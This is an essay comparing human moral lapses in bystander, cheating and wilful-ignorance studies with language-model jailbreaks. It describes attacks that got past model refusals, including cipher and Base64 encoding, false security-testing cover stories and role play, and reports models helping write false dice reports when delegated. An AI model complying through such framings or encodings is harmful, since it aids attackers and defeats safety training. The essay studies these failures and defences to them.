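Changing a game's name can also change how people play it, even when the rewards stay the same. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had Stanford University students play a prisoner's dilemma for money. In this game, each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. The researchers told some students it was the Community Game and others it was the Wall Street Game. In the first round, about two-thirds of students cooperated in the Community Game and about one-third in the Wall Street Game. Dormitory advisers had picked out the students they thought most or least likely to cooperate, but their choices did little to predict who cooperated.

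The norm of cooperation seems to depend on the game's name here, but anyone who heard "Wall Street" could also expect the other player to be selfish. Many people cooperate only if they think others will too, so a student who betrayed a partner in the Wall Street Game may have been following the same norm as one who cooperated in the Community Game.

Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tested this in 2012 with the names Community Game and Stock Market Game. The name again affected cooperation when both players chose at the same time. The effect vanished when only one player had a choice or when one player moved after the other. The name therefore seems mainly to have changed what players expected of each other. If the word "community" had simply made people more willing to cooperate, it should have done so in those other versions too.

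A change of wording within one language usually changes something else too. The name "Community Game", like the famous scientist's name in Meincke and colleagues' persuasion experiments, may change what is reasonable to believe about the situation. Researchers need to rule this out before they attribute the change in behaviour to a weaker norm.

### Why ciphers seem different

A model that refuses a request in plain English but answers the same request when it is written in a cipher has no obvious human counterpart. If someone hands a pharmacist a note in a simple letter code asking for a controlled drug without a prescription, she can't act on it until she has decoded it. By then, she has an ordinary request for a drug, and the rule applies as usual. Decoding also takes time, and she is likely to wonder why anyone would write such a request in code.

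If this is right, a person has to decode a coded message before acting on it, and the norm applies to the decoded meaning. A model can answer a coded request with a coded reply without writing the plain version.

The model may still decode the request internally. Aziz and colleagues' results suggest that models represent harm in a partly similar way across languages, including rare ones. Chua and colleagues found much weaker signs of harm when a programming task hid the request, but that may not apply to letter ciphers. The difference between people and models could be one of degree, with the pharmacist decoding the note completely and the model decoding the request only as far as answering requires.

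The foreign-language effect is some evidence against a strong version of the decoding argument, in which putting a case into familiar terms restores the full strength of a norm. If that were true, people who translated the footbridge dilemma in their heads should have judged it as native speakers did. Less proficient readers probably translate the most, yet in Costa's experiment they showed a larger effect than more proficient ones. For at least some of them, understanding the case evidently wasn't enough to give the prohibition its usual weight. But these readers still knew the man would die, so the result leaves open whether decoding helps people recognize that a norm applies.

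Experts who can use a notation without translating it are a better test. Consider an analyst who would never hand out a list of patients with their diagnoses, but who writes a database query that joins two tables and sends the result to a contractor. She reads the query as easily as English, and if someone asked what it returns, she would say names and diagnoses. If she hadn't thought of the rule until then, she would have made the kind of mistake that seems to have no human counterpart. (The example is invented, and a real case would require checking that she wasn't simply in a hurry.)

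Researchers could study this by teaching volunteers an artificial code until they responded to it faster than they could translate it. Some of the coded instructions would ask for something the volunteers refuse to do when asked in plain language. If fluent volunteers complied more often than beginners who still had to write out a translation of each message, people would not always need to decode a message before acting on it, although decoding would still seem to protect them. If the beginners also complied more often than people asked in plain language, decoding wouldn't fully protect them.

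A researcher can ask a model to write out the plain version of a coded request before responding. If refusals return, the missing step was probably decoding. The test also needs harmless coded requests, because a model may have learned to refuse the code itself. The version of GPT-4 that Yong and colleagues tested answered only 0.2% of requests in Base64, a far smaller share than Wei and colleagues had found a few months earlier with a different set of requests. OpenAI may have added safeguards in the meantime. Without results for harmless requests in Base64, we can't tell whether the model had become better at recognizing harm or had just learned to refuse Base64.

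## Which failures are neither a plain conflict nor a plain gap?

People can fail to recognize a case that their norms plainly cover, because they are in a hurry or would rather not know. If asked afterwards whether they saw that the norm applied, they may truthfully say no, as a person with a gap in their training would. But they already fully understood the norm, and often a competing goal kept them from noticing that it applied.

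### Late for a talk

The experiment with the theology students and the slumped man involved more than one kind of failure. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) had 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary prepare a short talk and then walk to the next building to record it. Some were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured man after two religious officials pass him by. The others were to speak about jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students they were late, told others to go right over, and told the rest they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed the man in the doorway, who coughed and groaned.

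Of the students with time to spare, 63% helped, compared with 45% of those who went right over and 10% of those who thought they were late. In total, 16 of the 40 students helped, counting any who only told someone else about the man.

Almost all the hurried students later mentioned that the man might have needed help, but many apparently hadn't worked this out as they walked past. Others seemed to have decided not to stop. They were hurrying because the experimenter was depending on them, so they had to choose between helping the experimenter and helping the man. Darley and Batson call this "conflict, rather than callousness".

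Of the ten students who thought they were late, nine didn't help the man. The published averages imply that three to five of those nine had seen that he might need help and four to six hadn't. The researchers scored a student 0 for not seeing a possible need, 1 for seeing it but doing nothing, and 2 to 5 for some kind of help. The four late students who were to speak about the parable averaged 1.0 and the other six averaged 0.5, so the ten scores total 7. The one student who helped scored at least 2, and at most 4 because neither group's total is higher than that. The remaining 3 to 5 points must come from students who scored 1 each.

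The scores depend partly on what students said afterwards, and a student who felt ashamed might have claimed not to have noticed. The researchers reduced this risk by first asking when the student had last seen someone who seemed to need help, without mentioning the man. Nine students is far too few to estimate how common each failure is, but the results do show that both can occur in one group and that a single rate of helping wouldn't distinguish them.

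Of the students preparing to speak about the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others, but the difference was not statistically reliable. A study this small could easily miss a real effect of that size. Still, it isn't surprising if the parable did little for the students who failed to notice that the person in the doorway was ill, since thinking about the duty to help strangers wouldn't have helped them recognize this.

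### Five steps to helping

EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* describes Bibb Latané and John Darley's five steps to helping in an emergency. A bystander has to notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, accept responsibility for acting, decide what to do, and do it. The first two steps belong to what Rest called sensitivity. The last two can fail for lack of skill or nerve, and *Empowering bystanders* gives fear of retaliation as one reason people who have decided to intervene may still hold back.

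Other people can cause the second step to fail. In one of Latané and Darley's experiments, smoke came through a vent while students filled in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those in a room with two of the researchers' assistants who ignored it. Students who did not report the smoke explained it as steam, air-conditioning vapour or "truth gas".

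When smoke entered the room, the students seem to have taken the others' calm as evidence that nothing was wrong, though some may have made up their explanations later to excuse having sat there. Neither a gap in what they had learned nor a selfish motive explains much, because smoke in a room is a familiar danger and reporting it would have protected them.

In another experiment, other people's calm could not mislead the participants. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put each student alone in a small room for a group discussion over an intercom. The other voices were all recordings, and one of the speakers seemed to have a seizure and begged for help. Before that voice cut off, 85% of students who thought nobody else could hear had reported the emergency, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought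 four were.

Many of the students who never left the room had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still undecided about helping, torn between guilt and the fear of overreacting or ruining the experiment. This looks much more like competing objectives than the smoke experiment does.

The third step complicates this, because a student who knows that four others can hear may assume that one of them has already gone for help. To that student, going too would seem pointless, and staying put would seem consistent with the norm. The failure then comes from a false belief about what other people are doing.

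Asking the students didn't settle which of these had happened. They said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this hadn't affected them, though the experiment showed that it had. People can evidently be wrong about why they failed to act, so the asking test is better for finding out whether they saw the norm than what outweighed it.

Surveillance footage gives a more favourable picture of bystanders. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) analysed footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of the conflicts, at least one bystander tried to calm the situation or help a victim. Most bystanders still did not intervene. On average, 16.29 were present at each conflict and 3.76 of them, a little under a quarter, intervened.

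A victim can have a good chance of being helped even if each bystander is unlikely to act. If n bystanders act independently and each helps with probability P, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

If each of five bystanders independently helps at the 31% rate from the seizure experiment, the chance that at least one helps is about 84%, almost the same as the 85% for a bystander alone. Philpot and colleagues found that each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by 1.1.

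The footage therefore doesn't refute the laboratory finding. It also can't be used to count norm failures, because someone who sees three people already separating the fighters has little reason to join in. However, the laboratory finding may not hold for violent or dangerous emergencies. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites an earlier meta-analysis in which the presence of others didn't reduce helping in such emergencies and could even increase it. A fight is harder to mistake for something harmless than smoke is, and other people can make it safer to step in.

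### When a fine changes the decision

The bystanders had to react within minutes, but people can also consider a decision at length without seeing it as a moral one. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, found that a weak penalty for uncooperative behaviour produced less cooperation than no penalty. In the experiment, which Max Bazerman and Ann Tenbrunsel describe in *Stumbling into bad behavior*, participants had an agreement to keep, and those who faced a modest fine for breaking it cheated more than those who faced none, even though the fine made cheating more expensive.

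In the second of the three studies, the penalty also changed how people saw their decision. Those who faced no penalty tended to see it as an ethical decision, while those who faced one tended to see it as a business decision, in which a small fine may be worth paying.

Mismatched generalization doesn't explain this result well. People applied the norm to the same agreement when there was no fine, so the norm must have covered the case. The fine introduced another way of looking at the decision, and the norm had less influence on people who adopted that view.

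But people may also infer from a small fine that the offence is minor, or that paying settles the matter. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found something like this in 2000 at day-care centres in Israel, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a small fine, and kept coming late after it was abolished. Perhaps these parents had stopped thinking of lateness as an imposition on the staff and begun to think of it as a service. If so, the norm itself had changed, which is different from parents failing to notice that it applied.

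People might also cheat because they resent being threatened, but resentment of the other player can't explain a result from a later trust game experiment. The most common response to a weak threat was to return nothing to the investor, even when players knew that chance, not the investor, had imposed the threat.

In *Ethical Fading*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004) gave a broader account of how people lose sight of the moral side of a decision. They named four contributing factors: euphemisms, a gradual slide from small breaches to larger ones, mistakes about what caused a harm, and the limits of people's view of themselves. They also argued that ethics training does little good if it ignores these factors, because people who no longer see the moral question won't use what they learned about answering it.

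This account has some tension in it, since Tenbrunsel and Messick call ethical fading a form of self-deception. To hide the moral side of a decision from themselves, people must have had at least some inkling of it. *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) puts more emphasis on unintended unethical behaviour. A negotiator absorbed in getting a good price might leave the buyer with a false impression and never think of it as deceit. Both probably happen, and when a participant calls a choice a business decision, the answer could reflect either.

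### Choosing not to know

In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang published an experiment that shows people avoiding moral knowledge. One participant, the dictator, chooses between two ways of paying themselves and a stranger. In the open version, the dictator can take $6 and leave the stranger $1, or both can get $5. In the hidden version, the dictator still sees that the options pay them $6 and $5, but not what the stranger gets. The stranger's payments are equally likely to be the same as before or swapped. If they are swapped, the $6 option is better for both people. The dictator can find out which case applies with one free click.

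Someone who wants to be fair should click. Many people didn't, and selfish choices became more common. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) reports the same result in a double-blind version, which makes it less likely that participants were only trying to look good to the experimenter.

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this type. About 40% of participants avoided the information. According to Medical Xpress (2023), people were 15.6 percentage points more likely to be generous when the researchers told them the consequences than when they could remain ignorant.

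If the option to stay ignorant changed only the behaviour of the 40% who used it, they must account for the whole 15.6-point difference. Dividing 15.6 by 40 gives 39%, so roughly two in five of the people who avoided the information would have acted generously if they had been told. Most of the others would presumably have been selfish anyway. For those two in five, the norm was strong enough to affect what they did if they knew the facts, and avoiding the facts let them keep the money.

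Some people may have skipped the information out of laziness or inattention, though. Vu and colleagues favour the explanation that many people behave generously to preserve a good opinion of themselves, and ignorance lets them keep that opinion while giving up less. Medical Xpress reports that people who chose to find out were 7 points more likely to be generous. This fits the explanation, since the people who looked would tend to be those who cared about the stranger, but it would also fit if generous people were more attentive. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking whether people skip the click as often when the hidden information can't lead them to give anything up.

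A dictator who doesn't click to see the stranger's payoff shows signs of both a conflict and a gap. If both options paid the dictator the same, they would have no reason to avoid the information, which suggests a conflict. But many dictators also follow the norm once the consequences are stated plainly, which suggests a gap. Asking them whether the stranger is getting $1 would also suggest a failure of recognition, because they don't know. However, they do know that the stranger might be, and that they could easily check.

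American criminal law treats some ignorance of this kind as knowledge. In a 2011 case, the Supreme Court described two requirements for willful blindness. A person must believe that a fact is highly probable and must deliberately avoid confirming it. An even chance might not meet the first requirement, but the concept still describes the dictators' psychology fairly well, because they already know enough to recognize what they would rather not find out.

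*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* points out that people hold on to a biased belief much more easily when their peers share it. In the smoke experiment, the others' calm may only have misled people. In a company where nobody asks how a supplier keeps its prices so low, the others' silence also gives each employee an excuse not to ask.

### Leaving the details to a machine

People can also avoid spelling out something they would rather not think about by giving vague instructions. In the dice experiments by Köbis and colleagues, some participants told a machine how to report the rolls by writing an explicit rule for each number. Others only set a goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit. Participants cheated more when they set a goal, because they could benefit from false reports without asking for them.

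Greed may have kept the participants from recognizing the dishonesty, but they probably understood what they were doing, because the machine's only task was to report rolls and it could raise profits only by overstating them. Researchers could test this by asking people what they expect the machine to report before they see its reports. People who predict inflated numbers have recognized the dishonesty and are using the vague goal only as an excuse, while those who predict honest numbers have not thought the instruction through because it was vague.

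Köbis and colleagues found that people who wrote instructions in their own words didn't always ask for more cheating from a machine than from a human agent. The agents' behavior differed more, since models followed instructions for full cheating far more often than human agents did.

When someone delegates to another person, a norm that fails with the first person can still work with the second. The first may have avoided thinking about the lie, but the agent has to report a particular number and may refuse to report a false one. When the agent is a model, many of those refusals disappear, and even an explicit ban on misreporting usually didn't restore all of them. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* therefore warns about both the requests people make and how readily machines carry them out.

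We don't know whether a competing goal can stop a model from recognizing harm, as it seems to in people. In principle, training could weaken this recognition along with refusals if recognizing harm led a model to refuse and raters marked it down for refusing. But the closest evidence suggests otherwise, because when Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful instructions, its harmfulness signal stayed largely the same.

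### A prank and a murder

On 13 February 2017, two women smeared a liquid on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The liquid was the nerve agent VX, and he died soon afterwards. Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a hidden-camera show. Siti Aisyah told Indonesian diplomats she thought the liquid was something like baby oil. The police believed the women knew it was toxic, because they had gone to wash their hands.

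No court decided the question. Malaysian prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Siti Aisyah in March 2019, and the next month Doan Thi Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of causing hurt by dangerous means.

Suppose the women were telling the truth. Their norm against killing had no gap, since anyone who objects to killing objects to killing with poison. No other goal outweighed the norm either, because they saw no conflict between it and what they were doing. They didn't know they were using poison, and other people had worked hard to hide this from them.

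Aristotle drew a similar distinction in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He held that people who act badly because they don't know what they ought to do are still to blame, but that someone who doesn't know the particulars of the act, such as that a supposed remedy is poison, does not act voluntarily and deserves pity if they regret it. Deception produces ignorance of the particulars. A gap in a norm's scope is a little like ignorance of what one ought to do, because the person has all the facts but doesn't see that the norm covers them.

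One can tell these apart by supplying the missing fact. If someone had told the women what the liquid was and they believed it, they would presumably have stopped at once. A person with a gap in their norm could hear every fact about the act and still go on. Likewise, GPT-4 could comply with a harmful request in Base64 even though the request contains all the information and the model can read it.

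Whether the women broke their norm depends on how it is stated. They broke "do not cause anyone's death", but so does a doctor whose drug kills a patient with an allergy that nobody could have detected. They did not break "do not do what you have reason to think will kill", provided that they had no reason to suspect the men who hired them. The second version is more useful for studying why norms fail, because only a violation of that version is evidence about the agent's hold on the norm.

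That proviso matters because people also have a duty to take reasonable care. Someone paid to rub an unknown liquid on a stranger's face might be expected to ask what it is, and failing to ask could violate that duty without violating the norm against killing. If they didn't ask because they wanted the money, they were willfully ignorant rather than simply deceived.

### False stories told to models

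Models are easier to deceive than most people, because a model often has no information except what the user types. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations. The attackers told the model it was working for a legitimate security company and testing defences, and they divided the operation into small tasks that looked innocent on their own.

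Security companies test their clients' defences this way, with permission. If the story had been true, much of the help would have been appropriate, so it isn't obvious that Claude's training was outweighed or failed to cover the case. More examples of harmful hacking requests wouldn't necessarily help a model that can't verify who is asking. It needs better information, such as proof that the client agreed to the test, or a monitor that reviews all the small tasks together.

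When a model helps a user who has told it a false story, deception can explain the failure only if helping would have been right had the story been true. A user who claims to be a distinguished chemist might deserve a fuller answer about a common solvent, but being a chemist doesn't make it safe to send a stranger instructions for a nerve agent.

A model also differs from the two women because many people may send it the same story. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to imagine the whole range of people who might plausibly send a given message. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people tell the same story and 10 are lying. If an answer does each honest person one unit of good, it does 990 units in all, so answering is worthwhile only if each liar would do less than 99 units of harm. The model should probably answer a question about household chemicals,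 though it will sometimes help a liar. It should refuse to help with a weapon that could kill thousands, even if 99% of those asking are honest.

A model that helps a liar hasn't violated a sensible norm in the first case, but it has in the second, even if it believed the story. It didn't need to know who was lying to see that it should refuse, but it mistakenly treated a policy for 1,000 people as a judgement about one.

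A story can also get a model to comply without deceiving it. Role play makes no claim to be true, and Millière observed that models can recognize absurd stories as unusual when asked. To test whether a story works by deception, a researcher could keep the request the same but add that the story is false. If the model refuses, it was probably relying on the story being true. If it still complies, the story must have worked some other way, perhaps by making the request look less like those in its safety training. The added sentence is also a hint that something is wrong, so the researcher should add it to harmless requests too, to check whether it causes refusals by itself.

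### Causes that can combine

Competing objectives and mismatched generalization can overlap, because the cause of a failure doesn't determine whether the agent recognized the norm. A competing goal can keep someone from recognizing that a norm applies, rather than leading them to override it. When a norm has generalized only partly, someone may recognize that it applies but have too little aversion to stop.

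| Main cause | The agent did not recognize that the norm applied | The agent recognized it and acted anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A competing goal | A dictator who avoids a free click; a student too hurried to see that a man may be ill | A student who sees that he may be ill but hurries on |
| A gap in what the norm covers | A dental student who misses an ethical problem that nobody has pointed out | Someone who knows that flipping a switch will kill but feels little reluctance |
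| Neither | A woman who believes she is playing a prank | A participant in Milgram's experiment who wants to stop but doesn't know how |

Some of these placements are debatable. The dental students may have lacked knowledge of dentistry, and the woman in the prank may have had more reason to be suspicious than she admitted. A real failure can also belong in more than one row. Wei and colleagues designed their combined jailbreaks to exploit more than one kind of failure, and a false story can both mislead a model and take a request outside the range of the model's safety training.

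It makes more sense to treat the two modes as causes, and to ask of each whether the failure would still have happened without it, than to treat them as exclusive categories. If a failure counted as mismatched generalization only when no other goal favoured the act, hardly any jailbreak would qualify, because a model trained to follow instructions has some tendency to answer any request. That definition would exclude even the encoded requests that Wei and colleagues used as their main example.

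The kind of failure affects what would prevent it. Someone who avoids information needs to be told the consequences without having to ask, and the late student needed a few more minutes. More examples of the norm would not help either of them much, but they might help a dental student or a model that has never seen a harmful request in a particular code.

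## Why do a person's norms usually reach further than a model's refusals?

More examples of a norm help only if the learner draws a broad enough rule from them. Parents mostly say "no" or "don't" about whatever a child has just done, yet the child grows up to object to many harmful acts that no one mentioned. A model's safety training may include thousands of harmful requests, but the model may still answer one written in a code it can decode.

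### Inferring a rule from examples

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, the philosopher Shaun Nichols, Kumar and other colleagues treat learning a rule's scope as a kind of statistical inference. They apply the "size principle", which psychologists had already used to explain how people learn words. Under this principle, the most probable rule is the one that covers the fewest cases while still fitting the examples so far, other things being equal.

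May's (2023) *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* illustrates this with dice. A friend has dice with 6 to 10 sides, picks one at random, and rolls it 12 times without getting a number above 5. Any of the dice could produce that result, but a six-sided die would do so about once in 9 attempts and a ten-sided die only once in 4,096.

Let |h| be the number of cases that a rule h covers. If the examples come at random from those cases, each has a likelihood of 1/|h|, and n examples together have a likelihood of (1/|h|)ⁿ. The rule's weight is this likelihood multiplied by the prior, which is how probable the rule seemed before the examples. The rule's probability is its share of the total weight of all the rules under consideration.

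Suppose a narrow rule covers 10 cases, and a broad rule covers the same 10 and 90 more. A learner starts out 99% sure that the broad rule is the right one, then sees three examples, all from the 10 cases that both rules cover.

Narrow rule: 0.01 × (1/10)³ = 0.00001

Broad rule: 0.99 × (1/100)³ = 0.00000099

The narrow rule is now about 91% likely, up from 9% after the first example and 50% after the second. But a single example from the other 90 cases would rule it out, however many examples had supported it, because such an example has zero probability under the narrow rule.

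This depends on where the examples come from. Suppose a boy hits his brother three times and his mother objects each time. The examples came from what he did, so they would have been the same whether her rule covered only hitting or something broader. They give him no reason to conclude that the rule covers only hitting, and he should remain 99% confident that it is broader.

### Ribbons on an island

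Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the principle on 480 adults and 120 children aged 5 to 8. Most participants saw an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. Participants then watched a video that singled out four ribbon wearers, all from the same group, and heard each time that wearing a ribbon was against the rule. They had to judge whether a ribbon wearer from the other group was breaking the rule too.

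The researchers varied the sampled group's share of the population. If ribbons are forbidden to everyone, it would be a strange coincidence for all four offenders to come from a group that makes up a fifth of the islanders, but much less strange if the group made up four-fifths. The table compares the adults with a learner who follows the formula and starts out thinking a general ban and a ban for one group are equally likely.

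| Sampled group's share of the island | Adults who applied the rule to the other group | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | Under 1% |
| 50% | 39% | 6% |
| 80% | 48% | 29% |

The adults noticed the coincidence, but they generalized much more than the formula does. The 7- and 8-year-olds also took account of group size. The 5- and 6-year-olds mostly didn't, and in about 60% of their usable answers they applied the ban to everyone, including a visitor from elsewhere. Partington and colleagues conclude that people start out expecting rules to apply broadly.

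A broad prior can't be the whole explanation, though. If we treat the share of adults as a typical adult's probability, a learner must start out 99.6% sure that the ban is general to produce the 28% in the first row, but only 69% sure to produce the 48% in the last row. No single prior produces both, so people probably respond to group size more weakly than the formula predicts, or some of them ignored the groups.

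People may get such expectations from rules they already know. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, call this kind of expectation an overhypothesis, meaning a belief about what rules are generally like. In their study, participants given one example of someone deliberately causing an outcome inferred a narrow rule, which forbade causing the outcome but not allowing it to happen. Past experience can therefore make people's norms narrower as well as wider.

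People can also widen a norm without seeing any new violations. May gives the example of Americans who came to accept gay people after a child or friend came out. They already loved that person, and many found it inconsistent to respect one same-sex relationship and condemn the rest. May thinks this looks quite different from statistical learning.

### The analogy with safety training

The size principle applies to safety training only by analogy. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network to make refusals more likely, and nothing in the research on people suggests that this process compares a narrow rule with a broad one. Developers also don't pick harmful requests at random, and they include harmless requests that the model should answer, whereas Partington's participants never heard that a ribbon was allowed.

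Still, the analogy suggests a prediction we can test. If nearly all the harmful requests in training are in plain English prose, they fit the rule "refuse harmful requests in plain English" as well as the intended rule, "refuse harmful requests in any form". Adding more requests of the same kind should then do little to help the model refuse harmful requests in unfamiliar forms, and might even make its refusals narrower.

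Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, trained two sizes of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests directly, using either about 800 such requests or 5,000. With more data, the smaller model answered fewer plainly worded harmful requests (3.5%, down from 7.5%). But it complied more often with three of four unfamiliar kinds of attack, including requests in a cipher (58%, up from 50%). The larger model got worse on only one of the four and clearly better on two.

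So the prediction holds at best for the smaller model. Even there, competing objectives may explain the result, because the larger dataset had 12 times as many helpful answers but only about 6 times as many refusals. The extra training in helpfulness may have outweighed the refusals.

### Hitting and pyjamas

A child who knows why an act is wrong doesn't need an example of every version of it. In the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel began testing whether young children understand such reasons. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, the leading authorities on moral development, had argued that small children see all rules as commands that adults enforce.

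The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the test that Turiel, Judith Smetana and others used. They told children about a transgression, such as hitting another child or wearing pyjamas to school, and asked whether it was wrong and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it, or if it happened at another school. By their fourth birthday, most children said that acts like hitting would still be wrong, but that acts like wearing pyjamas would be fine.

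More than 100 studies have found that preschool children can make moral judgements of this kind, according to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*. Three-year-olds gave reasons such as "because it hurts". *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* reports that three-year-olds also act on the distinction, enforcing moral rules on members of any group but conventional rules only on members of their own.

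A child who objects to hitting because it hurts can also object to anything else they can see is hurtful. A model that has learned to answer certain requests with a stock apology may not connect its refusals to harm in this way, even if it learned a lot about harm in pretraining.

But these studies varied who had permitted the act and where it took place, while the harm stayed obvious. A child who says hitting is wrong at every school hasn't shown that they would recognize harm in an unfamiliar form. The children were also judging other people's acts, and, as Hartshorne and May found with cheating, someone who judges correctly may still act badly.

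Children may also think hitting is wrong everywhere because they have never heard anyone defend it. Ayars and Nichols found in *Rational learners and metaethics* that people take widespread agreement as evidence that a moral claim is universally true. Children might draw that conclusion about hitting without thinking much about pain.

### Criticisms of Turiel's work

Turiel defined morality in terms of harm, justice and rights, and most of his critics say this is too narrow. Richard Shweder and colleagues compared people in Chicago with orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India. The Hindu participants thought it seriously wrong for a son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, and their answers followed the pattern that Turiel had linked to moral rules. Turiel and colleagues replied that those participants did see harm in the act, because they believed it would keep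 the father's soul from salvation.

Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told people stories, including one about a family that eats its dead dog, and asked them directly whether anyone was hurt. People in Recife, Brazil, were more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral violations, but social class mattered more than city.

These objections barely weaken the explanation of why norms reach far. The explanation requires only that children condemn obvious harm without being told to, and they can do that even if they also moralize about haircuts. Turiel's reply does show that a norm based on harm extends only to what a person believes is harmful. The dental students who overlooked ethical problems may have lacked knowledge of what is harmful.

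Daniel Kelly and colleagues (2007) and Daniel Fessler and colleagues (2015) pose a bigger problem for Turiel's account. They asked people about harms outside the playground, such as whipping and slavery, and the answers differed sharply from the pattern Turiel found. Adults may think the wrongness of some serious harms depends on time, place or authority. Other researchers dispute both studies' methods, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the question as open.

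Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, report that most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong, but that they disagree about using force on an authority's orders. For some people, then, the norm against violence may not apply when an authority orders force, so they would not be overriding it by obeying.

### Did models ever learn the rule?

A 2026 forum post, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, uses the contrast with people to argue against the optimistic view that capable models will pick up human values more or less by default because human writing is full of them. Inner misalignment means that training rewards the right behaviour but the model learns some other goal that happens to produce the same behaviour in training.

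If that view were right, the post argues, one of the easiest values to learn should be not helping people do things that will foreseeably cause serious harm. The rule is simple and common in the training data. Developers reinforce it heavily and have strong commercial reasons to make it work. Yet for years, models have complied with harmful requests when someone changed the language, tense or format. Anyone who understood the rule would recognize a request for nerve agent instructions in any of these forms, so the post concludes that models learned narrow substitutes for the rule, which fail outside the conditions of training.

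The post also says that models apparently detect that a request is bad even while they answer it, which doesn't fit the idea of a narrow substitute very well. If a model detects the harm, its knowledge covers the case even though its refusal doesn't. Measurements by Zhao, Chua and their colleagues suggest that this happens with persuasion and role play. They found little sign of detection when requests were hidden in code, so the post's explanation fits those requests best.

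The comparison also makes people look a little better than they are. They would recognize the harm in any language, but many of Milgram's participants recognized harm and went on causing it. Nobody attacks a person the way people attack a model, either. A commenter on the post observes that a carefully tuned jailbreak usually becomes much less effective when paraphrased, so attackers depend partly on trying many wordings. If a person gave way to one attempt in 200 and forgot each attempt before the next, an attacker with 1,000 tries would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

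### Conned, or playing someone else

One commenter on the post argues that the model may have been deceived. Many jailbreaks use a story in which helping would be right. A model that believes the story makes a reasonable moral decision based on false information, so its fault is gullibility. The commenter adds that a moral excuse would hardly work on a model that hadn't internalized some morality.

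Another commenter doubts that most jailbreaks work by getting the model to believe something false. Translating or encoding a request gives the model no false story to believe. The reply therefore explains some jailbreaks but not the examples the post relies on most, such as giving instructions for a nerve agent, which hardly any story would justify.

The same commenter argues that a language model isn't a single agent. It can simulate many characters, and developers train one of them, the helpful assistant, to behave well. When a jailbreak gets the model to play a different character, the assistant's values haven't changed, but the assistant is no longer the one answering. On this view, alignment is a property of individual characters rather than of the model as a whole, much as left-handedness is a property of individual people.

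The post's author accepts much of this but replies that the safety of the whole system is what matters. For alignment to happen by default, the assistant character would have to be easy to align and easy to keep in charge. The author thinks jailbreaks are strong evidence that it isn't easy to keep in charge, and the commenter agrees. The author considers them weaker evidence that it isn't easy to align.

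In experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues, the persona mattered less than the scenario or the instructions, which gives some reason to doubt that a change of character explains most role-play attacks. A defender of that explanation could say that a scenario alone can bring out a different character, but that would make a change of character hard to tell from any other failure to refuse.

### Teaching the rule itself

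In December 2024, OpenAI announced a method that might make a model's refusals reach further. Its paper, *Deliberative alignment* (2024), attributes many earlier failures to two causes. Models had no time to reason before answering, and they had to infer the developer's rules from labelled examples because training never showed them the rules.

The second problem resembles that of the participants on the island, who had to guess a rule from four violations. Parents can usually do better by telling the child the rule. May quotes Nichols as saying that only "a sadistic parent" would train a child by reinforcement instead.

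OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives the model requests together with the relevant safety rules and collects answers whose reasoning refers to those rules. Next it deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining text, so that the model learns to recall the rules itself. Finally, during reinforcement learning, a second model that can see the rules helps score the answers.

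OpenAI reported that o1, trained this way, was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing jailbreaks without refusing harmless questions. It also reported that o1 generalized strongly to situations outside its safety training, but gave no figure in the announcement. In OpenAI's main example, a user asked for help evading the police, writing the request in a simple letter cipher and telling o1 not to print the decoded message. The model decoded the request in its reasoning, noted that the user was trying to trick it, consulted the policy and refused.

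A pharmacist with a coded note would have to do much the same before acting on it. The example shows a model can also take this step, but OpenAI chose it as an illustration, so we can't infer much from it about how often o1 did so.

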